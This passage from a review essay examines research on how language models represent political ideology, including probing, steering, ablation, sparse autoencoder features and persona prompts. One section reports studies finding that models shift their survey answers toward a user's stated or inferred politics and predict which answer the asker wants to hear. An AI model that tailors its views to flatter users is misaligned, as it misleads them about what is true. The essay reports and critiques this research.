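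Cubing the scores keeps lawmakers in the same order but squeezes the moderates together, so the rank correlation barely changed. The share of variance that Llama-2's best probe explained fell from 82% to 61%, so the activations match the original spacing better than the cubed spacing. The sine transformation scrambles the order, and the correlation dropped to about 0.55. Party probably explains much of the remaining correlation, since a probe that only separated Democrats from Republicans would still beat chance. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 has a transformed score of 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 has −0.96.

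Party is a problem for the main result too. Suppose that two parties are the same size and do not overlap on the scale, which is roughly true of the 116th Congress. If a probe always gets the party right, its rank correlation is

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25 × (rank correlation within each party)

A probe that puts every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but orders the members of each party at random, scores 0.75. A score of 0.87 requires a correlation of only about 0.5 within the parties. The probes therefore seem to contain some information about which members of a party are more moderate, but most of the 0.87 could come from party membership alone. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party, which would show how much information the probes contain beyond party membership.

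### From lawmakers to news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, and the models had probably seen them in training, so a probe might have detected only a memorised score for each name. Kim and colleagues raise this possibility and test it on 400 popular news outlets. They took their measure of slant from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate each outlet's articles together.

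In the new prompts, the researchers requested a statement from a news source and began the reply with "[outlet] reported that". They applied the 32 best lawmaker probes to the new activations instead of training new probes. The predictions correlated with the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

Fox News has no voting record, so probes that had only found stored DW-NOMINATE scores would have failed this test. Probes could still pass by detecting an outlet's reputation, because many web pages describe Fox News as conservative and MSNBC as liberal. A model could learn to associate those labels with the names without representing how anyone at the outlets thinks.

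The same probes did less well on political parties outside the United States. Across 411 of these parties, the predictions from Llama-2's probes had a correlation of 0.531 with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research dataset. The correlation was 0.920 for New Zealand, 0.916 for Australia and 0.845 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for some other countries. The probes seem to capture an American version of left and right that carries over best to countries with similar politics, or to parties that English-language text describes in similar terms.

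Kim and colleagues also used the probes to score every token of essays as the models wrote them. These prompts named no politician. The scores turned liberal in passages about supporters' belief that immigration brings benefits, and conservative in passages about the problems immigration can cause. The examples are persuasive but hand-picked, and the researchers leave a systematic test to future work.

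These essays are hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents the author. A balanced essay on immigration has one author throughout, yet the score swings as the essay moves from one side's arguments to the other's. The direction seems to follow the position under discussion at each point, much as the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the emotion relevant at each point.

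### Steering the essays

Kim and colleagues then steered the model with the probes' weights at the K most predictive heads, for every token it wrote. They multiplied the steering strength by the standard deviation of each head's activations, and used negative strengths to steer toward liberal statements and positive ones toward conservative statements. The prompt again named no speaker. It asked for a statement about an issue and began the reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that".

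The experiment produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of nine issues, seven steering strengths from −30 to 30, six values of K from 16 to 96, and three models. Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the essays, all from Llama-2, on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings of the same essays agreed closely with the human average (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so GPT-4o rated the full set. A sample this small, from one model, is weak support for automated ratings of all three. The rating prompt in the appendix numbers the scale in the opposite direction to the results, but the sample essays make clear which way the steering pushed.

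With 64 or more attention heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Unsteered essays leaned liberal in all three models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least on subjects such as free speech and trust in science. The researchers suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. On gun control and climate change, liberal steering produced much longer essays than conservative steering.

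At a strength of 20, Llama-2 wrote that immigration should be based on merit and on "freedom and liberty" instead of "socialism or globalism". On same-sex marriage, at the same strength, it contradicted itself, writing first that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice, whatever their gender, and then that marriage is between a man and a woman. A consistent conservative would not write this, and it looks more like the model's usual answer with a conservative one added.

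At steering strengths beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's responses coherent, and at −50 Mistral kept repeating "or are not able to work". Kim and colleagues do not compare their directions with random ones of equal size. Generic damage is unlikely to explain the steady movement from liberal to conservative as the strength increases, but such a comparison would show how much of the effect is specific to these directions.

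Steering heads in Llama-2's first 21 layers changed the rated slant (a correlation of 0.540), while steering heads in the last 11 layers had no effect (−0.022). Yet one of Llama-2's ten best probes is in layer 26, with a rank correlation of 0.840. Ideology is easy to read from that head, but what the model will write may already be determined by that layer.

The most informative test for author inference used two subjects that were too recent to be in Llama-2's training data: a 2023 strike by American car workers, and the ADVANCE Act, a law that supports nuclear power. The researchers gave the model a neutral list of facts about each and asked for its opinion. The strength of the steering correlated with the slant of the answers at 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the Act. The model praised the Act for helping marginalised communities when steered left, and for reducing dependence on Russia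 and China when steered right.

This bears on the second link, because a direction found from politicians' names changed what the model wrote about events that were not in its training data. The result resembles the experiment by Joshi and colleagues in which a small network extended an author's truthfulness to an unfamiliar operator. The evidence is weaker here, though, because the list of facts already mentioned Russia, China and environmental repairs on tribal land. Steering might only have changed which of these facts the model emphasised.

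### Judging, voting and rewriting

An internal state that represents a conservative speaker should affect more than the wording of an essay. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, fitted the same kind of probes to Llama-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then steered the models while they performed three other tasks.

In the first task, Llama-2 had to label political statements as liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the 240 statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers on six subjects, including abortion and aid to Ukraine. When Zhang steered Llama-2 strongly to the left, it labelled most statements conservative, and when Zhang steered it strongly to the right, it labelled most of the same statements liberal. A partisan judge might behave the same way, since centrist views look right-wing to someone far enough to the left. The result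 also counts against the simple explanation that steering left makes every left-wing word more likely, because the model wrote "conservative" more often when steered left.

Llama-3.1 mostly did the reverse. Zhang varied the number of steered heads from 8 to 96 and, for each setting, correlated steering strength with the average label. All five correlations were negative for Llama-2, from −0.72 to −0.99. For Llama-3.1, four were positive and one was negative. Qwen resembled Llama-2 in four of the five settings. Each correlation is based on only seven averages and measures how steadily the labels moved, not how far. The paper's stated coding of the labels would reverse the signs, but Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 would still disagree. Steering Llama-3.1 towards "liberal" usually made it answer "liberal", which fits the simple account fairly well.

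In the second task, the model had to say, "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With a liberal persona, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With a conservative persona, steering shifted Llama-3.1's answers as expected and hardly changed Qwen's, but steering Llama-2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that voting depends on something other than this ideological direction, or that post-training makes the models resist steering.

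A simpler explanation is that the prompt already states the voter's politics. How an American liberal would vote is close to a factual question, and a model can answer without adopting any outlook. Zhang (2026) makes a related suggestion in a later version of the work, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, that the assigned persona fixes the model's internal state too firmly for steering to change it. Settling this would take separate experiments on persona prompts.

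The third task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 judged that steering Llama-2 left made the rewrites more liberal and steering it right made them more conservative. In one example about transgender students, the left-steered rewrite added "systemic oppression", while the right-steered one became incoherent. Steering therefore overrode the instruction to be neutral, but it did not reliably change a simulated vote.

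### Images

Zhang's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Chicago also applies the direction found in text to images. It uses Qwen3-VL, which divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a token that passes through the same layers as text. Zhang applied a probe trained on politicians' names to those tokens and averaged the scores over each image.

The average score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, and at 0.58 across 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member. Zhang acknowledges that the model may simply recognise the faces. The parties' members also differ in sex, age and race, and the thesis does not control for these differences.

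The same probe gave liberal scores to photographs of dense cities, diverse crowds and Pride flags, and conservative scores to photographs of cattle, cowboys and gas stations. The photographs came from a general collection of 25,000 with no political labels, and Zhang treats the patterns as suggestions for further study. They seem to fit a learned association between subjects and politics better than an inference about an author. A photograph of cattle has no speaker, and the prompt doesn't instruct the model to imagine one. The simpler explanation is that cattle and conservative politics appear together in the training data, though the model could be guessing who would take such a picture.

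Zhang then steered Janus-Pro, a model that draws images one token at a time. For the prompt "A politician", steering left produced softer facial expressions and steering right produced more severe ones. In images of Hillary Clinton, steering left produced a high-collared Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Chinese officials, and steering right produced a black leather jacket. These results are weaker evidence than the essays because there are only a few illustrative images and no comparison with random directions.

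### The European Parliament, and names without politics

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same attention heads matter outside the United States. Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament and compared the results with those for four U.S. Congresses. The members' left-right scores come from roll-call votes, using a method similar to DW-NOMINATE.

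| Best head's rank correlation | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, spelling names backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

European ideology was readable, but much less clearly. Nourji suggests that the models were trained on less text about most European members, and that left and right in Europe may not match the American scale. Party structure may also contribute, because American lawmakers fall into two well-separated groups and identifying a lawmaker's party is enough for a high score, while the European Parliament has several groups spread along the scale. The age of the data does not explain the difference, since results for Congresses from the same period were almost as good as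 for the recent one.

Heads that predict ideology well in Congress tend to predict it well in the European Parliament too. Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology in each legislature, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from any two Congresses correlated even more closely, at 0.95 to 0.99 for comparisons with the 116th.

That does not mean that the models use the same direction for both. Two probes on the same head can have quite different weights, and Nourji compared how well the heads performed without testing the weights from the American probes on European members. The prompts were also nearly identical, both ending with a name and "said that". Some heads may simply be good at carrying facts about whoever is about to speak, political or not. Using the same prompts to predict something non-political, such as the politicians' ages, would test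 this.

Nourji asked the models to write the name of each member of Congress backwards, a task unrelated to politics (last row of the table). Probes on the models' activations during this task still predicted the members' ideology with correlations of 0.682 to 0.771, close to the 0.75 that knowing party alone would give in an evenly divided Congress. Asking for a political statement instead raised the correlations by 0.08 to 0.20.

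Much of what the probes detect in these experiments is therefore information the model retrieves whenever the name appears. It retrieves Elizabeth Warren's politics even when asked to spell her name backwards, just as it might retrieve her home state. This information represents her as a person, but not yet as a speaker the model is about to imitate.

Naming the speaker in the prompt also lets the model skip the first link of author inference. To test that link, researchers have to withhold the name and let the model work from the text, as *The Amplifying Mirror* did with congressional tweets. Naming a speaker is better suited to testing the second link, but most of the steering experiments removed the name and steered along the direction instead. They show that the direction can change the views the model expresses, but not whether the model uses it when it writes as Warren. Ablating the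 direction while the model writes as Warren would test this more directly.

### One axis or several

A probe trained on one score can only find one direction, so predicting DW-NOMINATE scores from the activations does not show that a model stores politics as a single number. DW-NOMINATE has a second dimension, which captures regional and racial divisions, and the European scores have one for attitudes to European integration. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji tried to predict these second dimensions.

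Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, replaced the single axis with four:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Example topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education |

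They gave GPT-4o 970 news headlines and had it write about 10,000 statements from each pole in total, with no named speaker. They then derived directions from eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes averaged 92% to 96% accuracy across the four dimensions, taking the best layer for each. Subtracting group averages was less accurate, at 64% to 92%. A method that finds the main pattern of variation between paired statements, without using labels, scored between 50% (chance) and 84%.

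A single left-right probe did nearly as well as the specialised probes for four axes on statements similar to those in the training set. On statements from a political quiz and a media-bias exercise, the single probe lost accuracy while the specialised ones stayed accurate. This suggests that the single probe had partly learned which topics and phrases went with each side in the training set.

In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, which Hu and colleagues count as left, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, which they count as right. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. They describe this as confusion between left and right that the later layers resolve.

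The definitions offer another explanation. The keywords for economic equality include regulation and a planned economy, and those for civil authority include regulation and centralisation. Both sets of statements are about state control, so similar directions in an early layer may accurately reflect the texts. Assigning liberty to the left and authority to the right also fits American politics badly on guns, where conservatives usually argue for liberty. The civil dimension had the lowest accuracy in all eight models.

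Steering along these directions also changed what the models wrote. Mistral-7B originally gave a balanced answer about inherited wealth, but defended it enthusiastically when Hu and colleagues steered the model to the economic right. Slightly stronger steering made it repeat phrases such as "believe that support". In another test, they asked the model about raising taxes on the rich and recorded the most likely next word at each layer. With right-wing steering, the middle layers favoured "negative", but the last two layers switched to the start of a reply calling the question subjective. If this pattern is common, a model could represent a partisan opinion internally while its post-training keeps that opinion out of the answer.

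The evidence fits one broad political axis with finer structure beneath it. American politicians' positions on different issues tend to go together, so a single direction is enough to predict their votes and to shift essays on subjects from abortion to climate change. But that direction transfers unevenly to foreign parties, does not reliably control simulated votes, and loses accuracy on unfamiliar statements, while separate directions do not. The finer structure matters for inferring an author's politics because many people hold mixed views. A model with only one political axis would have to represent a libertarian who wants lower taxes and open borders as a moderate.

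### Chat models and base models

Almost all of these results come from post-trained models, where the "I" in "I believe that" is the assistant. This makes the steering results harder to interpret, because steering may change the assistant's own views or switch the model to a different speaker. A switch of speaker would be the more natural interpretation in a base model, which has no trained assistant character.

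At most one of these experiments used a base model. Kim and colleagues briefly report in an appendix that they repeated the probe analysis on Gemma-2-2b and again found a linear representation of ideology in the middle layers. Google uses the name "Gemma-2-2b" for the base version and adds "-it" for the instruction-tuned one, but the researchers do not state which they ran, and they report no steering experiment on it. Nourji lists how base and instruction-tuned models compare as an open question. Llama-2 is available in both forms, so running the same 552 prompts through each would show how much of the political direction is already present after pre-training.

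## Experiments on political text without a named author

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam tested the first step of author inference by looking for traces of the author's party in a model's activations as it read unsigned text. Tam gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. The model saw only the text of one tweet at a time.

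A tweet can reveal its author's party or identity even without a name. One senator mentions "My @SenateGOP colleagues", and Senator Chuck Grassley's abbreviations and mentions of touring Iowa's 99 counties almost identify him. Other tweets contain hardly any clue, such as one by Senator John Cornyn that consists of "Ice cream?" and a link.

### The party signal, layer by layer

Tam recorded the residual stream at the last token of every tweet, then trained a linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the author's party. Each probe was a logistic regression, which outputs a probability.

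| Layers | AUC on held-out tweets |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | just above 0.92 |
| 15 to the last | 0.92–0.945 |

Tam interprets the rise as a sign that the model is forming an abstract political representation. But part of the rise may occur simply because many of the tweets end in a web link. The last token may then be a fragment of an address, and attention needs some layers to carry information to that token from the rest of the text.

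Tam chose to steer at layer 18, where the signal is stable and enough layers remain for a change to affect the output. The probe's AUC at this layer is 0.935 on held-out tweets. The headline figure of 0.945 seems to include tweets used to train the probe.

### Why the model's own answers are worse

When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4% of the tweets. This accuracy can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.935, which measures how often a probe ranks a pair of tweets, one from each party, in the right order. Suppose that 30% of each party's tweets contain no clue, and that a probe gives all of these the same middling score and ranks the rest perfectly. Its accuracy is 85%, because it can only label the tweets without a clue by chance and gets half of them right. Its AUC is about 0.96, because the only pairs it cannot order are those in which neither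 tweet contains a clue, and these make up 9% of all pairs.

Tam offers blank tweets as part of the explanation, but they cannot be the whole explanation. If they alone reduced the model's accuracy to 64.4%, about 71% of the tweets would have to be blank, and no probe could then score above roughly 0.75. Comparing the model and the probe by accuracy is fairer. The two parties' average probe scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart, so if the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off midway between the averages would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly.

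For many tweets that the model labels wrongly, the activations therefore still contain clues to the party. Tam suggests that the model uses this information implicitly, in its tone and choice of sources, even when it gives the wrong label. But the probe was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. A probe can learn that a certain hashtag or state goes with one party in this collection, even if the model never makes that connection.

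A classifier trained on the words alone would show how well such clues predict the label, but Tam doesn't report one. Garg proposes comparing a probe with both a floor and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full text. If word counts alone scored 0.90 on these tweets and the ceiling were 0.95, the probe's score of 0.935 would be evidence only about the 0.05 between them.

### Why subtracting the averages works poorly

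Tam also built a direction by subtracting the Democratic average from the Republican one. It reached an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes the shortfall as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions.

A gap about as large as Tam's can arise even when a single direction captures nearly everything there is to know about party. In an invented example, activations have two entries, and the Republican average is higher by 1 in both. The first entry varies widely for unrelated reasons such as the length of the tweet (a standard deviation of 3), and the second varies little (0.5). Subtracting averages gives both entries equal weight, so the noise in the first pulls the AUC down to 0.68. A trained probe gives the first entry almost no weight and reaches 0.92.

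The example also shows why a probe that detects the party well can be a poor guide to what the model does. When the party changes, both entries of the activations change by the same amount, but the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second entry. Steering with the probe's weights would therefore push the activations in a different direction from the one they follow when the party changes.

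### Topic, position and author

A probe for party can succeed by detecting who the author is, what they write about or which side they take.

The first problem is the split between training and test data. Tam divided the tweets into five parts, or folds, for cross-validation and does not mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. Congress has 535 voting members at a time, so the average member probably contributed hundreds of tweets, and a random split would put tweets by nearly every member in both the training and test data. A probe could then score well by recognising the styles of individual members, such as Grassley. Tam's finding that the probe's direction changes little from fold to fold is not evidence against this if the same members appear in every fold. Holding out all the tweets by some members for testing would remove this shortcut.

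Topic is harder to remove from a text than the author's name. Republicans from farming states tweet about cattle, and a probe could learn to associate cattle with Republicans. Senator Jon Tester of Montana would be a useful test case because he was a Democrat who tweeted about ranchers going broke. If his ranching tweets score as Republican, the probe is responding to the topic.

Even when tweets share a topic, a probe could separate them by the position they take, without the model representing who wrote them. For example, Senators Patty Murray and Shelley Moore Capito both tweeted about child care under President Biden's spending plans, but Murray praised the plans and Capito attacked them. Evidence that the model represents the author would have to come from text that takes no position, such as Senator Roy Blunt's appeal to vote for an aquarium. If a probe trained on other members' policy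 tweets could predict the sender's politics from such messages, topic and position would be much weaker explanations for its success.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* comes closer to this test, though it measures only the models' answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o and the same Llama model to guess the party of 3,511 debaters on Debate.org and 1,992 Reddit users. The debaters had declared their party, and the researchers labelled the Reddit users by their activity in partisan forums. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise political content and removed whatever it flagged from the non-political texts.

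| F1 score (chance is about 0.5) | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o, one text after filtering | 0.608 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o, each user's most confident guesses after filtering | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama, one text after filtering | 0.615 | 0.528 |
| Llama, each user's most confident guesses after filtering | 0.657 | 0.745 |

Filtering reduced GPT-4o's performance only slightly, so overt politics explains only a small part of its success. A single text gives a weak signal, but combining a user's texts strengthens it, as we would expect of evidence about an author.

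The topics that remain after the filter still carry political information. GPT-4o did nearly as well on debates about religion as on debates about politics, and the words associated with its confident guesses included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". It also does not clearly beat simple word statistics on a single text. A word-frequency classifier trained on labelled Debate.org arguments scored 0.612 on the unfiltered non-political arguments, against 0.619 for GPT-4o, which had no training examples. A stricter control would compare only Debate.org debates between a Democrat and a Republican, which would hold the topic fixed because two debaters always argue about the same proposition.

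### Steering with the party direction

Tam next had the model complete 150 sentence openings on disputed issues while steering it along the probe's direction, adding a vector 15% to 30% as long as the activation. Tam also ablated the direction.

| Opening | Steered left | Steered right | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | give every American full health insurance | be "a nightmare for taxpayers", according to Rep. Mo Brooks | be a step back for patient care |
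| Repealing Obamacare would… | be "reckless", according to Harry Reid | raise costs for people who are already ill | lead to a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | a "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | a power grab by Trump, although a larger court would be constitutional | a disaster for American democracy |
| Bernie Sanders represents… | the progressive wing of his party | the radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

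Tam groups the effects into three patterns. On some openings, such as Medicare for All, the stance reverses. On others, only the style changes. For example, text steered either way opposes repealing Obamacare, but the left-steered text quotes a Democratic leader while the right-steered text cites the American Cancer Society and similar groups. In the third pattern, the model invents quotations, which Tam could not trace to the real people named as speakers. These people are usually from the matching side, although right-steered text quoted Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who is not an obvious conservative.

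The invented quotations resemble author inference more than anything else in the study, since steering the model towards a party produces speakers from that party. In the Supreme Court example, however, steering left produced a Democrat who raised the objection that Republicans usually made. His party matched the steering direction but his outlook did not, whereas author inference predicts that both should match. Names also appear near partisan vocabulary in the training data, which could explain the choice of speaker without the model representing a person. The model invented a source even when Tam ablated the direction, heading its text on the Supreme Court with a byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley.

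Five other openings had no explicit political content. Asked where in the US to move, the left-steered model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while the right-steered model suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. On the meaning of the American Dream, the left-steered model brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, and the right-steered model brought up a conservative radio show. Steering made no political difference to advice on home energy or cars. The right-steered list of cars began with a Tesla and a Prius, although a model representing a conservative author might be expected to mention a pickup truck.

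Tam calls the effects systematic and describes the three patterns with selected examples, but does not report how many of the 150 completions moved the expected way. The paper also does not show the unsteered completions for comparison or report a test with random directions of equal size. In a follow-up, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

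*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that steering can shift Llama-3.1-8B's politics. The researchers steered the model's attention heads and measured its average position on a political questionnaire. The average moved towards the intended side under all eleven wordings of the prompt, and steering also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

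### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating the party direction made the Sanders completion neutral, but other completions still had a political lean. They still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients and the repeal of Obamacare as a crisis. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what ablation removed at layer 18.

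The sizes of the interventions suggest a fourth. In the follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 along the direction and the average Republican tweet scores 0.080, a difference of 0.166. The average score on 84 unsteered prompts, most of them similar to the openings above, was 0.169. Setting the score to zero therefore moves a typical prompt by about the difference between the two parties' average tweets. The follow-up's strongest push along the same direction moved the score by 12, about seventy times as far.

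Steering that strong is weak evidence about ordinary use. Ablation could provide stronger evidence, but its results cannot settle the question here because readers need the unsteered completions to see what ablation changed.

### Talking points inside the direction

To see what makes up the party direction, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for the same tweets. It has 32,768 features, exactly 64 of which are active at once. An earlier version with the usual penalty on total activity failed because more than 27,000 features were active on an average tweet. At layer 18, a probe that used only the features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations, so the features keep most of the party signal.

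Of the ten features with the most weight in that probe, Tam recognised five as political content. For each, Tam read the thirty tweets that activated it most.

| Feature | Content of its top tweets | Party of the top thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration | 30 Republican |
| 27699 | Republican opposition messages | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
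| 19268 | Voting rights and progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

These are party talking points. A model that represented a Republican author would probably have features for what Republicans say, but so would a model that had only learned which phrases occur together. A feature for the author should also be active when a Republican senator writes about corn or ice cream. Tam did not report testing this, and the top thirty tweets are the least likely to include such examples, since they are the most extreme cases.

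Some features respond to writing style. Feature 7612 responds to heated language from both parties, with 16 of its top tweets from one party and 14 from the other. In the follow-up, Tam found that feature 32143 responds to numbered lists and formal citations, on subjects from Hamas to civil rights. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 top tweets that Tam counted, so a numbered answer gets a slightly more Republican score regardless of its content.

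### The same direction in the base model

Tam's follow-up examined what post-training does to the party direction by running the 84 prompts through both the base and the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model often wrote in the voice of the organisation it was describing. It continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as the civil liberties group might, and completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" by praising free enterprise and limited government in the conservative think tank's own terms. The Instruct model described both organisations in the third person and listed their positions.

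The base model behaves as it would if it were inferring the author, because a sentence like that could well come from the organisation's own website. But the prompt contains the organisation's name, so the model could also be reproducing words that usually follow that name.

Scores along the party direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. Tam cautions against reading the base scores as partisan because the probe was trained on the Instruct model's activations. The five talking-point features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Tam had found those features in the Instruct model as it processed tweets, so it can still represent the talking points, but a short neutral opening does not activate them.

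Steering with single features also affected the two models differently. When steered with the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing what they were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training cuts the connection between partisan representations and the output. "Weakens" would be more accurate, since steering along the whole direction did change the Instruct model's answers in the first study. If the result holds for other models, post-training breaks the second link, so the model detects a partisan author but no longer takes on that author's outlook.

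### From authors to users

*The Amplifying Mirror* concludes that a model which infers a user's party gives answers that match it. None of its experiments tests this, because Tam varied the tweets and the steering but not the user.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same survey questions and changed only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

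Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified asker as left-leaning. Before answering some of the questions, the models had to predict which answer the asker wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. Models that initially leaned further left also tended to move further right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), which the researchers treat as a sign of accommodation. This evidence is weak because there are only six models, and each one's starting point is used to calculate how far it moved.

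So users do influence the answers, as Tam supposed. But these users stated their politics, so the result again doesn't test the first link. It also doesn't show whether the model is agreeing with a conservative user or continuing in that user's voice, since either would move its answers to the right.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used subtler cues. They asked ten models about disputed issues in two wordings, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In every model, each wording moved the answers towards the side that uses it. Changing the wording reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The models may be inferring the author's politics from a single phrase, but the cause could equally be association, because the loaded phrase is part of the question and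 changes what the question implies.

A second experiment kept the questions fixed and added a short biography of the user. When the biography stated an ideology, the answers given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, although all four are related to how Americans vote. If the models infer a user's politics from these facts, the inference has little effect on their answers.

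Remarks that express an attitude may be stronger cues. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored comments by invented people in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions without stating those people's politics. ChatGPT's answers then followed the views the comments implied.

All of these studies measure behaviour, so they cannot show whether a direction like Tam's is involved. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a direction learned from one kind of text will work on another. Holmov, Huang and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which users state facts about themselves, such as their gender or education. On similar prompts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B predicted these attributes with an F1 score of 0.99. On natural conversations, where the task was to predict what the model believed about the user,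 the score fell to 0.43. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70.

Both sets of prompts in that comparison came from users. A probe trained on senators' tweets would also have to transfer from an author the model reads about to a person it is talking to. This would be easy to test by running Tam's probe on conversations with users whose party is known and checking whether the score still reflects the user's party when the user pastes in a tweet from the other party.

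## Experiments that assign the model a political persona

If the second link of author inference holds, a model that represents a conservative speaker should also judge things as a conservative would, including things the prompt never mentions. A direct test is to assign the model a persona, keep the questions the same, and record how its representations of other concepts change. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) ran this test in *Persona Perspectives*, using liberal and conservative personas and thousands of ordinary words.

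### One sentence, 9,493 words and 33 axes

The researchers assigned each persona with one sentence in the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation: "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They compared the results with two baselines, an empty system prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". The assistant prompt shows how much assigning any role changes the results.

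Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Tam had also used. They took the 10,000 most common English words and set aside grammatical words and the words they needed to build the axes, which left 9,493. They put each word into five short prompts, such as a request to define it or to say what comes to mind on hearing it. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, three-quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged the five activations. They did this under all four system prompts, so each word has four representations.

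They then built 33 semantic axes, which are directions for contrasts such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis comes from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible":

axis = average over the ten pairs of (representation of positive word − representation of negative word)

The method comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). They checked it against a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales like these. Across 32 axes, the correlation between words' positions in the model and their average human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Most axes therefore capture a contrast that people recognise, though some only weakly.

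Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee built the 33 axes separately under each system prompt. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between a word and an axis gives the word's position on that axis, and the cosine between two axes measures how closely the two contrasts are related in the model.

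### How the personas rearrange political and moral terms

With an empty system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak association between "liberal" and "good" (0.21). This association was strong under the liberal persona (0.75) and reversed under the conservative persona, where words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

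The axes themselves changed in the same way. A positive number in this table means the liberal end of the political axis points towards the favourable end of the other axis.

| Cosine of liberal–conservative with | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| us–them | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| good–bad | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| successful–unsuccessful | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| strong–weak | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| wise–foolish | 0.39 | −0.37 |

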